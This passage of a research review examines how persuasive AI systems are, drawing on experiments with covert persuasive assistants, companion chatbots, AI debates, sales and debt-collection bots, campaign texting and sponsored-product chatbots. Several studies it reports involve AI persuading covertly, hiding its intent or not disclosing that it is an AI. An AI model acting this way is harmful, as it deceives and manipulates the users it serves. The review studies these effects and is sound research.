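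Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who did hear the assistant's side of the argument, still far below that of the open chat. The third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views didn't shift detectably more. That difference of about one conversation is too small to rule out that effects build up over repeated conversations.

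With these instructions, the assistant could persuade people who did discuss the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the assistant, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Participants also showed signs of resistance, though more to the assistant than to its arguments. People in the covert group were more likely than those with an ordinary assistant to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11), but their use didn't fall detectably during the study. Ordinary users might be less suspicious, because participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

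### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot might gain influence because people come to rely on it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make the chatbot warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal.

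People at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice and using information it provided, was 2.7 points higher with those versions. The topic made a larger difference. In the first week, people who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot 7.2 points more than people who discussed politics, and in the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points. A companion's growing influence may therefore be greater over personal decisions than over political opinions.

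Four weeks of contact also shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. The warmer versions simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experiences, so talking with them may have seemed like evidence on that question. The result therefore doesn't show that a companion could change someone's mind about an unrelated topic, such as taxes.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had details from a questionnaire, and the third's had no information about the person. Repeated exposure did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. But everyone had all five conversations, so some of the change over time could have come from people getting used to the task and its questions.

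Neither experiment shows whether a familiar AI argues more persuasively than an unfamiliar one. Velez and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect among people who had trusted their assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. A direct test would give people an AI companion for a month, then randomly assign either that companion or a new chatbot to make the same case for a policy.

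### People and AIs that argue back

Real groups usually include people who disagree. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, a single unconvinced AI reduced attitude change, and a sceptical friend might do the same. To benefit from apparent agreement, an AI would have to keep such people out of the conversation or outnumber them.

Rival AIs could also argue back. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that decisions about laws and policy typically involve rivals competing to persuade the same people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether claims about it were true. In each session, either two AIs argued for opposite answers or a single AI argued for an answer chosen at random.

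When the lone AI argued against a person's starting answer, it changed their mind 51 percent of the time if they had been right and 75 percent of the time if they had been wrong. People's accuracy went from 61 to 60 percent with a lone AI, and from 63 to 70 percent with two opposing AIs. They also switched answers less often with two AIs. The benefit of hearing both sides was clear for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for sceptics.

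Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with little-known scientific topics. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among people who read a debate between two AIs, but did not improve among those who questioned a single AI. The debate readers started with lower accuracy, which left them more room to improve.

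In both studies, the side supported by the facts had an advantage, so opposing AIs didn't cancel each other out. In a dispute over values, the facts may not favor either side. No published experiment appears to have exposed the same person to AIs on both sides of a political question and measured the change in their opinion.

Equally persuasive AIs on opposing sides would cancel out only if they reached the same people equally often. Suppose each AI moves the people it reaches 9 points towards its side, and the effects add. If one side reaches 60 percent of voters and the other reaches 20 percent, average opinion moves 0.6 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 3.6 points towards the side with more reach.

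Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could neutralise malicious ones. They argue that social media rewards outrage, and that honest campaigners can't impersonate people or deceive them. The debate experiments give more reason to hope that the truth will prevail, but they guaranteed both sides equal time, which a social media feed doesn't do.

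## Do people prefer to hear arguments from humans?

An AI can only persuade people who listen to it, and many people say they would rather deal with a human. If they act on that preference, experiments that assign them to an AI overstate both its effect and its advantage over human persuaders.

However, whom people say they prefer to talk to can differ from whom they choose, and both can differ from how they judge an organisation that sends an AI to talk to them. None of these shows whether the AI changes their minds. Suppose a campaign's chatbot messages a voter about a proposed tram line. She would rather talk to a volunteer, but it is late and none is available, so she asks the chatbot what the line would cost. Her support rises from 40 to 48 out of 100, even though she later tells a friend that using a machine was creepy and she trusts the campaign less.

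### Reactions to political outreach

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how people judge campaigns that use AI. In it, 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom each named a political issue that mattered to them, then imagined hearing from a campaign on the other side. The researchers randomly varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot contacted them, and whether the contact offered information or tried to change their opinion using "persuasion techniques".

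Participants didn't have conversations, and the researchers didn't measure changes of opinion. Their "persuasion penalty" is people's extra disapproval of outreach that aims to persuade, not a loss of persuasive effect. The table gives the average differences on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | AI instead of human: US | AI instead of human: UK | Persuasion instead of information: US | Persuasion instead of information: UK |
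|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid such campaigns | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

People found the use of AI about as unacceptable as an open attempt to persuade them, but much less threatening to their freedom. They were no less willing to talk to the AI than to the human. That result has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so any reluctance specific to AI was probably small.

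Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that few people wanted to discuss an important issue with any opponent, so AI could not reduce their willingness much further. This explanation is only partly convincing, because average willingness was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK on a scale that starts at 1, and an intention to persuade did lower it in the UK. But the same participants said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns that commonly used AI. Perhaps they were curious about one such conversation but expected to tire of many. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had earlier found that people were less willing to join a political deliberation if an AI facilitated it.

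The researchers expected AI to make attempts at persuasion seem even worse, but they found no sign of that. In the UK, using AI lowered the perceived benefit of informational outreach by about 0.5 points, but that of persuasive outreach by only about 0.1. A civic group that uses a chatbot just to answer questions might therefore lose more goodwill by doing so than a campaign that people already resent would.

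Some people may find an AI easier to talk to than a human. British participants who avoided talking politics with people they disagreed with were more open to AI, relative to a human, than other participants were. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. AI might therefore reach some voters who would avoid talking to a canvasser.

### Whom people choose

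People value a reply more when they think a person wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed it to either an AI or a human. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. In the first study, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations.

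Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for the human, and the other 60 percent chose the AI. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the research, reports that some would wait just for a human to read about their experience. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people who waited expected more understanding and care from a human, while those who chose the AI mainly wanted speed or were curious.

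The length of the wait made no detectable difference. If people had seen the delay as a real drawback, far fewer should have accepted a two-year wait than a short one. The 40 percent may have been expressing a principle more than making a choice whose consequences they expected to face.

In Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, 691 participants across four experiments chose whether to get replies from a human or an AI, and they chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time. In the most realistic experiment, people described six situations from their own lives and chose who should respond to each, knowing they would later receive two of the replies.

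Participants still rated the AI's replies as more empathic. The AI's advantage was much smaller when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people whose earlier replies had scored well. The ratings aren't a perfectly fair comparison, because people may have chosen the AI for situations that suited it. The choices may also understate the preference for humans, because people who choose many times and lose nothing by it can try both out of curiosity.

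Nearly four in five job applicants who could choose between a human recruiter and an AI voice agent chose the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, even though applicants found it less natural than a human and technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of its interviews. In the experiment, described in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

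Convenience may explain this, because the AI let applicants book an interview sooner. They had a practical task to get done, whereas people describing a bereavement or a break-up wanted sympathy. The AI also asked questions instead of arguing a case, so the experiment shows whom people will talk to when something is at stake, without testing whom they would let persuade them.

How strong would a preference for humans have to be to cancel AI's lead? In the typed contest with professional canvassers, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points and the AI by about 12.8. Suppose people could choose between them and a share s chose the AI. The AI would shift average opinion by 12.8 × s and the canvassers by 6.9 × (1 − s), so the AI would have more influence overall if

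s > 6.9 / (6.9 + 12.8) ≈ 35 percent

In the experiments by Wenger and colleagues, people chose the AI 38 to 43 percent of the time, so a preference of that strength would leave the AI slightly ahead. But choosing a source of sympathy is different from choosing someone to argue with, and people who choose an AI may be easier or harder to persuade than those who don't.

None of these experiments let people choose whether a human or an AI would argue with them about politics. A good test would ask everyone which they preferred, give a random half their choice, and assign the rest to a human or an AI at random. Results from the people assigned at random would show whether those who prefer a human are harder for an AI to persuade. Results from the people who got their choice would show how much influence humans and AIs each have when people can choose between them.

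### Sales and debt collection

The best-known evidence that people resist persuasion by a machine comes from sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a highly structured call from a voice bot or a human worker. Bots that didn't identify themselves as bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the bot's identity before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7 percent.

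That is a far larger drop than in the text persuasion experiments, most of which found that an AI label made little or no difference. Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, whereas the customers had not asked for a call and lost nothing by refusing the offer. Luo and colleagues report that hang-ups don't explain the result. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

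The drop was smaller when disclosure came later in the call and among customers who had used AI before. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because in 2019 few people had held a fluent conversation with a machine, and customers may have taken a call for spam when the bot identified itself at the start.

A recent trial suggests that an AI can sell about as well as human staff even when it says it is an AI. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a text-based sales agent made by his company, on 100 shopping, travel and service websites. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26 percent of visitors who chatted with Javo bought something, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with staff. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8 percent as much as one with staff.

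This comparison leaves out anyone who saw that the assistant was an AI and never wrote to it. A separate comparison with having no agent counts every visitor, and there Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9), so disclosure didn't stop it from being useful. But people browsing a shop's website already have some interest in buying, unlike most people who get a sales call.

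Debt collection is a harder test, since callers ask people to do something they would rather not do. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to late borrowers at a Chinese consumer finance company. For a random selection of debts, AI callers handled half and human callers handled the other half until the fifth day after the payment was due, when humans took over all of them.

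By the fifth day, the AI callers had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the humans. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30, but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay if the caller was an AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. They weren't more likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine may feel less binding. The AI may also have been worse at conversation, since its calls were 31 seconds shorter on average. The system dates from around 2021, and an upgrade to its speech recognition and understanding that year raised early collections by 3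 percentage points. A current voice AI might narrow the gap further, but better conversation wouldn't help if people feel no obligation to a machine.

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports another two field experiments, which found the reverse. AI agents that didn't disclose they were AI collected 49 to 94 percent more from borrowers than human workers did when the emotion the agents displayed suited the situation. If borrowers took the agents for people, a promise to an agent would have felt as binding as a promise to a person. That would fit the explanation Choi and colleagues propose, although the two projects used different systems.

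### Does the preference depend on the subject?

People seem to prefer a human most when they want to feel cared for. When Rubin and colleagues had an AI write replies that only showed understanding of someone's feelings, people rated them almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. The human label improved ratings when the replies claimed to share the feelings or expressed concern. Knowing that an argument comes from an AI may therefore matter little if it relies on facts, but more if it appeals to shared experience.

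The evidence is less clear on moral and personal matters. Wenger and colleagues cite research in which people were averse to AI advice on societal issues, relationships and moral dilemmas. But judging by the title of one of those papers, by Böhm and colleagues, people can think less of an AI's competence without thinking less of its advice.

People might even prefer to hear from an AI on embarrassing subjects. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people worried less about negative judgement after receiving support from an AI than from a human. Someone ashamed of a debt or a prejudice might speak more openly to an AI, which would give it more information to use in persuading them.

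### Is the preference fading?

More than a billion people now use AI, so an aversion based on unfamiliarity should weaken. Consistent with this, customers in the 2019 sales calls who had experience of AI minded the disclosure less. But they may have differed in other ways, such as being younger or more comfortable with technology. Wenger and colleagues also cite some evidence that good experiences with AI reduce aversion to it.

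The human label's advantage for sympathetic replies shows no sign of fading. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study with 272 people and a newer AI model. The advantage was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 originally. The difference could easily be chance, and Zhao's participants were older, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage is growing or shrinking. Familiarity might also affect choices and feelings differently, since people can get used to asking a chatbot for help while still valuing a friend's sympathy more.

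### Does the preference protect people?

A preference for humans can't protect people who don't know they are talking to an AI. In the 2019 study, undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient workers. An operator who expects people to avoid bots also has a reason not to disclose them.

Even when people are told they are talking to an AI, a preference for humans protects them only if they act on it. Most of the job applicants took the faster option, and so did 60 percent of the people Rubin and colleagues offered an immediate reply. Often there is also no human to choose. A local campaign with three volunteers, for example, can't talk to everyone, so many voters would be choosing between talking to an AI and talking to no one.

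AI's low cost can also outweigh a strong aversion to it. At 1.8 percent of the cost of a human conversation, a persuader could hold about 56 AI conversations for the price of one human conversation. Suppose the AI would be as persuasive as a human if undisclosed, but disclosure cut its effect by 80 percent, about as much as in the 2019 calls. The 56 AI conversations would still have about 11 times the total effect of the human conversation (56 × 0.2 ≈ 11).

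That calculation assumes an unlimited supply of people to talk to. A lender has only so many borrowers, and Choi and colleagues found that AI callers were less cost-effective than humans even after counting the salaries saved, except on small debts, where the two were about equal. A candidate in a small district also has a limited number of voters, and the harm from putting one of them off could outweigh the money saved by using AI.

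## Do the effects survive outside paid surveys?

Outside a paid survey, people can ignore an AI's message, hear the other side or forget what the AI said, and those who change their minds may never act on their new views. Text-only experiments could therefore overstate AI's real influence even if they correctly measure its effect on people who pay attention.

### How many people would listen?

A campaign's total influence is the number of people it contacts, multiplied by the share who engage and by the effect on each person who does. Survey experiments measure only the last of these.

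The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Results from typed chats are consistent with this argument. In the largest set of experiments, the most persuasive combination of model and prompt was less than twice as persuasive as the average.

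CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns experimented with AI texting during the 2026 US midterms to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. The available figures give some idea of how many people reply, but they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and they come from the companies and groups that ran the programmes.

One such group, Defend Our Courts, used an AI assistant to support Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group said it had texted more than 1.1 million voters it classed as undecided, and that more than 10,000 had responded. That is a response rate of about 0.9 percent, and some replies may only have been requests to stop the texts.

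*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports similar figures from a partner at the texting company Vector Political. He said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts, which would mean that 0.5 to 2 percent of the people contacted do so. The company also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts.

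Taylor's easy win doesn't show that the texts helped. If all 10,000 people who responded had a full conversation, and these conversations raised Taylor's support among them by 5 percentage points, she would have gained 500 votes, about 0.05 percent of the number of people texted. The campaign couldn't have detected an effect this small by leaving some voters untexted. For a yes-or-no outcome, the earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes gives 16 × (0.5 / 0.0005)² = 16 million voters per group, and Wisconsin has fewer people than that.

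It would be much easier to randomise people after they reply, giving some a persuasive conversation and others only neutral voting information. Detecting a 5-point difference would require 16 × (0.5 / 0.05)² = 1,600 people per group. Multiplying the measured effect by the reply rate would give the conversations' effect on everyone contacted.

A company that runs a popular chatbot could reach its users without texting them, but they seldom bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Politics, policy or social issues came up in 5.75 percent of the conversations, elections or voting in about 0.5 percent, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the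 hardest to persuade.

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters a paid invitation to join a months-long study, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Joining such a study is a bigger commitment than answering a text, so this rate isn't an estimate of how many people would talk to a campaign's AI. But it does show how unusual the participants in such research may be.

### What would a persuaded voter cost?

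Chen and colleagues, who had found a chatbot about as persuasive as a video of a teacher, estimated what each method would cost a campaign. They used the formula

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ rise in the share who support the policy

In their survey experiment, both methods raised support for charging immigrants without legal status the lower in-state rate for college tuition by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. A "persuaded voter" therefore means one extra supporter of that policy, not one extra vote for a candidate.

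Two small advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms invited people to talk to a chatbot, to find out what a conversation costs. The first cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68. At 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation, that is about $74 per persuaded voter. The second campaign offered people $1 to take part, and a third estimate used the price of recruiting people through the survey site Prolific.

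| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed rise in support | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid participants from Meta | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, participants from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

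*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the paper gives almost the same range, $48 to $75.

Chatbots look cheaper in this table only because Chen and colleagues treated the two methods differently. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. Because campaign advertising often has minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion, Chen and colleagues used 1 percent for videos. But they assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect, which they acknowledge may be too generous.

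With the experts' median, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If both kept their full survey effect, an advertisement would cost $0.05 / 0.05 = $1 per persuaded voter and a chatbot $48 to $74. A chatbot is therefore cheaper only if the share of its survey effect that it keeps in the real world is at least 48 to 74 times the share an advertisement keeps. That could happen if advertisements keep 1 percent of their effect, but if they keep 14 percent, chatbots would have to be several times more persuasive outside surveys than in them.

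Chatbots may well keep a larger share, since people who start a conversation have chosen to pay attention. But the $53 estimate counts all 102 people who wrote at least one message, and only 73 of them wrote a second. The median participant in the survey experiment wrote four. Counting only people who wrote at least two messages raises the cost to about $73. Chen and colleagues also found from the transcripts that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta.

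More persuasive chatbots would change this comparison less than cheaper ways of finding listeners would. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models were about one and a half times as persuasive as a short video on the same tuition policy. An advantage of that size would cut the required ratio from 48–74 to 32–49.

Chen and colleagues conclude that advertisements are easier to scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them even at 1 percent of the survey effect, or about 294,000 at the experts' median estimate. They also estimate that Meta advertisements reaching 130 million adults could lead to 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters, more than YouTube's lower figure. That estimate is fragile because it assumes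 that half the country's adults would respond as 8,253 people did to a university's advertisement.

### Are survey participants easier to persuade?

Before their eight-week study, Velez and colleagues had 1,000 Prolific participants discuss either universal basic income or an unrelated subject with an AI. The persuasive conversations moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. In a similar experiment among the registered voters in the main study, a single openly persuasive conversation on the same policy moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

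The voters therefore moved between 44 and 64 percent as far as the Prolific participants. This may mean that regular survey-takers are easier to persuade, but the voters had answered questions about basic income every week for months, which could have settled their opinions. If Prolific participants are unusually persuadable, that would affect much of the research on AI persuasion, because many experiments recruit them.

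The rigid format of survey chats may also change how persuasive an AI is. In Havin and Kleinman (2025), *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, 200 people in Israel considered five policy questions, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Half discussed them in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram, with either another person or a bot based on GPT-4. They could write as much as they liked and send several messages in a row. The other half read short paragraphs by a person or an AI. Everyone knew in advance whether their partner was human.

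| Format | Answers changed after contact with AI | Answers changed after contact with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram conversation | 19.2% | 23.6% |
| Written paragraphs | 18.4% | 21.2% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Havin and Kleinman conclude that the AI was persuasive in natural conversation, but they had no control group to show how many answers would have changed anyway. People changed their answers more often when they started out disagreeing with their partner, which suggests that the conversations had some influence, though its size is unclear.

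The tie between AI and humans is less surprising given that a second model shortened the bot's messages and rewrote them to match the participant's style, so the bot couldn't overwhelm people with information. In the contest with expert debaters, limiting an AI to human length and speed also produced a tie. The Telegram conversations were more natural than survey chats, but participants still had to cover all five questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have discussed them by choice.

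### How long do the effects last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked with an AI or a human persuader in their contests. From the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people rated the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95 percent confidence interval for the later effect |
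|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14 percent of AI's effect remained at the follow-up, and its lead over humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, and people who return to a survey may differ from those who don't. But people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and AI's lead held up when the researchers adjusted for dropout.

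The remaining effect is larger than shorter follow-ups might suggest. In an earlier typed experiment, about 40 percent of the effect was left after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60 percent each month, a shift of 12.9 points would fall to about 0.1 after five months. This compares different experiments, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

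Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The part of the effect that lasts is therefore better evidence of real persuasion than the much larger immediate effect. However, a campaign that can reach people in the final days before a vote doesn't need its effect to last for months.

The researchers also gave people from the fundraising experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. By then, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' conversations had a detectable effect on how much people gave to Save the Children.

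### Do changed opinions lead to action?

AI can also persuade people to act, at least when the action takes little effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI asked people to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group discussed something non-political with an AI. The researchers counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

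The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. In the first experiment, people also donated more of their bonus to the organisation, an increase of 4.9 percent of the amount available. These results are evidence against the objection that AI only changes ratings, though signing a petition during a paid survey is much easier than voting or volunteering.

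However, a larger effect on opinion didn't predict a larger effect on action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used 15 combinations of model and conversation type in its first experiment. The correlation between their effects on support for the petition and their effects on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasive strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

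This is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With only 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is wider with eight strategies. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so there was little variation to predict.

In the first experiment, telling the AI to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the two kinds of prompt raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the information prompt had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies. The largest effect came from a prompt that let the AI combine techniques, such as asking for small commitments and helping people plan when and how they would act.

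The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support a cause, but the signatures it won came mostly from people who did. Someone who already favours disarmament needs a reason to sign now, not dozens of facts about missiles. Experiments on changing opponents' minds might therefore be of little use to a campaign that wants to mobilise its supporters.

Speech conveys facts more slowly than text. If facts matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions, switching from text to speech might weaken an AI's ability to mobilise supporters less than its ability to change opinions. This is an inference, because the petition experiments used only text.

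### When people ask the AI for help

A persuasive AI doesn't have to find willing listeners if people come to it for advice. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 frequent ebook readers each chose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot that promoted those books in one of four ways.

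| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

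Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The 34-point gap between the persuasive chatbot and the one that only listed sponsored books first is the fairest measure of what persuasion added, because both used the same interface. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference, although the 5.7-point drop does not rule out a small effect.

Hiding the AI's intent made its promotion harder to notice but also less effective. That fits the small effect of the covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested. But the hidden sales pitch still worked on many people. The shopping chatbot had an easier task than Velez and colleagues' assistant because every conversation was about the decision it was meant to influence, and few participants probably had strong views about the books on offer.

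After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Most took the dollar, and only 30 to 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that people who were persuaded to choose a book valued it as much as others valued theirs. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer people toward one of several similar products, but not that it can make them spend money they would otherwise have kept.

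When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot. Most of those who had kept their book before the reveal still kept it afterward.

A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates is in a similar position to the shoppers, because the AI doesn't have to bring up the subject. Such requests are rare, but people who make them may be undecided and want an answer. The conversation could have a large effect on them, unless they already have a firm preference or check the answer elsewhere.

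### Why voice and video face the same limits

People can ignore a voice call or a video as easily as a written message. Velez and colleagues built an assistant that people could talk to hands-free, but it still had to wait for a suitable opening to bring up basic income.

Broadcast and online messages can have small effects even when they include speech and moving images. According to *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), one study of presidential campaigns estimated that seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican television advertisements raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points. In another study, about 140 mostly like-minded political advertisements on Facebook or Instagram produced negligible changes in attitudes.

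In the paper's own field experiment, seeing roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months generally shifted party preferences more than the best-studied campaign methods do. An AI character might have a similar effect if it could attract and keep a regular audience.

A voice or face could help an AI attract more listeners as well as persuade each one more, but it could also put people off. More people might answer a call than reply to a text. In the Texas experiment with recorded campaign calls, 31 percent of the targets picked up, but that was in 2006, and the figure doesn't show how many would agree to a ten-minute political conversation with a machine.
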